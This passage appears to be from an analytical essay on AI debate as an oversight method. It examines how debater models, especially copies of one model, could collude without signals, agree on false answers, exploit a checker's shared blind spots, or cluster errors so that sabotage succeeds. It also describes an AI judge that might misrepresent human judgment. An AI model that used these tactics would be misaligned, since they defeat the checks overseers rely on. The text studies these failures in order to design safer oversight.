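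Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that training converges. They matched versions of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier or later in training. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training and Bob after about 25%, with no clear sign that the two were cycling through strategies. This can't rule out a better strategy that none of these versions tried. The much smaller models that Guan and Hou trained barely learned, so convergence isn't guaranteed.

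A better protocol could make the equilibrium easier to find. Under the rules that Li and colleagues designed, for example, a debater gains by being honest whether or not it expects its opponent to be. But the debaters still have to care about the reward and try being honest.

Even at equilibrium, collusion could make the remaining errors more dangerous. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions per run, 1% of its actions are errors, and sabotage requires five errors in one run. If the errors are independent, about 0.3% of runs will contain five or more. If the agent instead makes five errors in every fifth run and none in the others, the error rate is still 1%, but sabotage succeeds in 20% of runs. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as possible, and they would reset the agent between runs so that errors can't build up. They add that the agent might still coordinate its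 errors across runs because every run uses the same underlying system.

### Two copies of one model

Debaters are often copies of one model, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, but this doesn't automatically make them cooperate. When Bob wins with an objection, training reinforces the objection, even though Alice loses her reward. Using copies also keeps the debaters evenly matched.

The danger is that the model might come to care about how its copies do. Alice's and Bob's rewards always add up to 1, so a model that valued both equally would be indifferent between exposing a flaw and hiding it. Any other aim it had could then determine which it did. Copies would also probably share those other aims, whereas two models from different developers might not.

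Copies of the same model may be able to collude without exchanging signals. If Bob expects Alice to reason exactly as he does, he can stay quiet about her mistakes on the assumption that she will stay quiet about his. The standard definition of an equilibrium doesn't cover this possibility, because it is based on what one player would gain by changing strategy while the other player's strategy stays the same.

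Copies of the same model could collude more easily than different models, but the limited evidence from markets doesn't show that they do. Lee describes an earlier experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of sellers using the same model colluded no more strongly than pairs using models from different companies.

### Paying debaters to agree

An overseer might reward agreement so that an honest debater has less to lose by conceding. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and agreement scores *c* for each debater. Evenly matched debaters expect ½ each if they argue, so both prefer to agree once *c* is above ½, even if the answer they agree on is false.

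If Bob's chance of winning an argument is *q*, he prefers agreement when *q* is below *c*, and Alice prefers it when 1 − *q* is below *c*. At *c* = 0.6, both prefer to agree if Bob's chance is between 40% and 60%. If Bob can show the judge the missing 3, his chance is 80%, so he will still object. The reward for agreeing therefore stops debaters from arguing mainly when the judge would find the dispute hard to settle, which is when an overseer most needs to hear both sides.

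Now add a check that exposes a false agreement with probability *x*, in which case each debater gets −1 instead of *c*. False agreement then pays

(1 − *x*)*c* − *x* = *c* − *x*(1 + *c*)

on average. For evenly matched debaters, this falls below the ½ they could get by arguing when

*x* > (*c* − ½) / (1 + *c*)

At *c* = 0.6, that is 0.1/1.6, or 6.25%.

| Payment for agreeing | Both prefer unchecked agreement if Bob's chance of winning is | Exposure rate above which false agreement stops paying |
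|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | never | 0% |
| 0.60 | 40–60% | 6.25% |
| 0.75 | 25–75% | 14.3% |
| 0.90 | 10–90% | 21.1% |

Collusion is hardest to deter when the debaters are evenly matched. Otherwise, one debater has a better than even chance of winning, so a lower exposure rate is enough to make that debater argue rather than collude.

The calculation behind the 6.25% rate leaves a lot out, although that rate sounds easy to achieve. The check may also reject true agreements, and if it does so more than 6.25% of the time at *c* = 0.6, honest debaters will stop agreeing too. The penalty also can't stop Alice and Bob from agreeing on a false answer they both believe.

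The most serious omission is that a checker may share the debaters' blind spots. Suppose a checker exposes 10% of false agreements because it catches every arithmetic error but never notices a misread task. Debaters who know this can agree falsely about misread tasks without risking exposure. The exposure rate therefore has to be high enough for every kind of error the debaters can recognise, not just on average. A checker that shares the debaters' interests is worse still, because it may find an error and not report it.

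No experiment discussed here trained debaters on such a reward. The closest evidence comes from training a single model to give the most common answer among its own attempts. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that this improved models specialised in mathematics but failed with the other existing models tested. On science questions, one general-purpose model improved at first but collapsed after 500 training steps, as it moved towards giving a single output to maximise agreement. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a similar collapse, in which the reward for agreement jumped while accuracy on new problems fell.

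However, rewarding agreement doesn't always end this way. In experiments from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), when most of a model's answers to a problem had been wrong, the majority became correct about three times as often as chance variation would explain. Training on the true answers still gave better results. An agreement reward can apparently improve a model for some time before it does harm, so early success is weak evidence that the reward is safe.

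### Scoring reports against each other

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, explain that simply penalising disagreement might lead agents to all choose the same fixed action whatever the truth is. They propose scoring each agent by how well its report predicts the other agent's report, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

In their example, the truth is equally likely to be 1 or 0, and each of two agents receives a private signal. If the truth is 1, both signals are high. If it is 0, one is high and the other is low. An agent that expects the other to report honestly gets the best score by being honest too, and two honest reports always reveal the truth.

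An honest agent scores 0.67 on average under these rules. But if both agents always report "high", each scores 0.78, and the human acts correctly only half the time. Two unrelated agents would struggle to sustain this, since either could raise its score to 1 by reporting "low" instead. Copies of the same agent that expected to make the same choice would have less reason to worry that the other would switch. The method also requires the designer to know what each signal leads an agent to believe about the other, which is hard to know for a language model.

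### A critic paid to overturn agreements

If a payment for agreement puts Alice and Bob on the same side, the overseer can add a third model, Carol, who earns a reward for persuading the judge to reject what they agreed. This restores the opposition that the payment removed. But if Carol loses nothing when she fails, she will object to everything, including correct programs. Suppose she earns 1 for a successful objection, loses *b* for a failed one and gets 0 for letting the agreement stand. She should then object only if her chance of success is above

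*b* / (1 + *b*)

which is 20% when *b* is 0.25. That is her chance of convincing the judge, so she may still raise false objections that sound convincing.

If the results of Elasky and colleagues carry over, Carol will help only if she is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and she should probably work out her own answer before reading the agreed one. None of these studies tested a critic rewarded specifically for overturning agreements.

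Buhl and colleagues propose holding several debates about each research paper their agent produces and using the paper only if it passes all of them. This repetition helps less than it seems to, because the debates can share blind spots. If each debate independently caught a false paper 30% of the time, ten debates would miss only 2.8% of false papers, but if all ten had the same blind spot, the last nine would catch nothing that the first had missed.

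Alice or Bob could also take Carol's role. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes borrowing leniency from competition law, which reduces penalties for companies that report their own cartels. If a debater who exposed its own false agreement received 1, while its partner received −1, each would do better by confessing than by keeping the 0.6. The overseer would have to verify confessions, because otherwise debaters could gain by disowning true agreements. This proposal is also untested.

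### Known answers and different models

Questions with known answers are a simpler check, since the overseer can recognise every false agreement on them. If the debaters can't tell which questions these are, the exposure rate equals the share of all questions that have known answers. At *c* = 0.6, slightly more than one question in 16 would be enough. But these questions may be easier or more familiar than the ones an overseer needs help with. Debaters that recognise them can answer those honestly and collude on the rest.

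Using models from different developers should reduce shared errors, but perhaps not by much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to make the same mistakes if they came from the same company or were more accurate. Mixing developers might therefore become less useful as models improve.

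Mixing models doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. In Lee's pricing experiment, mixed markets were about as collusive overall as markets with a single model. Adding Gemini, which started with the highest prices, tended to make a market more collusive, while adding Claude tended to make it less collusive. Only markets with all four models were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. An overseer would have to test the particular combination of debaters.

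Instructing debaters not to collude may not help much. In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, telling sellers not to collude made no difference, while outside enforcement reduced collusion. Sellers who share a profit differ from debaters, but the result supports working on checks and rewards before relying on a prompt.

### A judge who can say no

Most protocols let the judge reject an agreed answer, but judges may not use this power. GPT-4o-mini hardly ever did when it judged Disagreement Resolution. Weak model judges can also do badly even when they hear both sides. In the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, debates made the smallest judge much less accurate. Such a judge would presumably find it even harder to assess an agreement that nobody disputes.

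An AI judge might also collude with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues would use a model that imitates human judges, and worry that it could deliberately misrepresent human judgment. They suggest testing that the judge is incapable of the planning and deception this would take, but doubt that a very capable judge would pass. A weaker judge is less likely to collude, but it is also less able to find the flaw in an answer that both debaters defend. Letting the judge run the sorting program on 3, 1, 3 would help with both problems, because the judge wouldn't need to understand the code or trust anyone's account of it.
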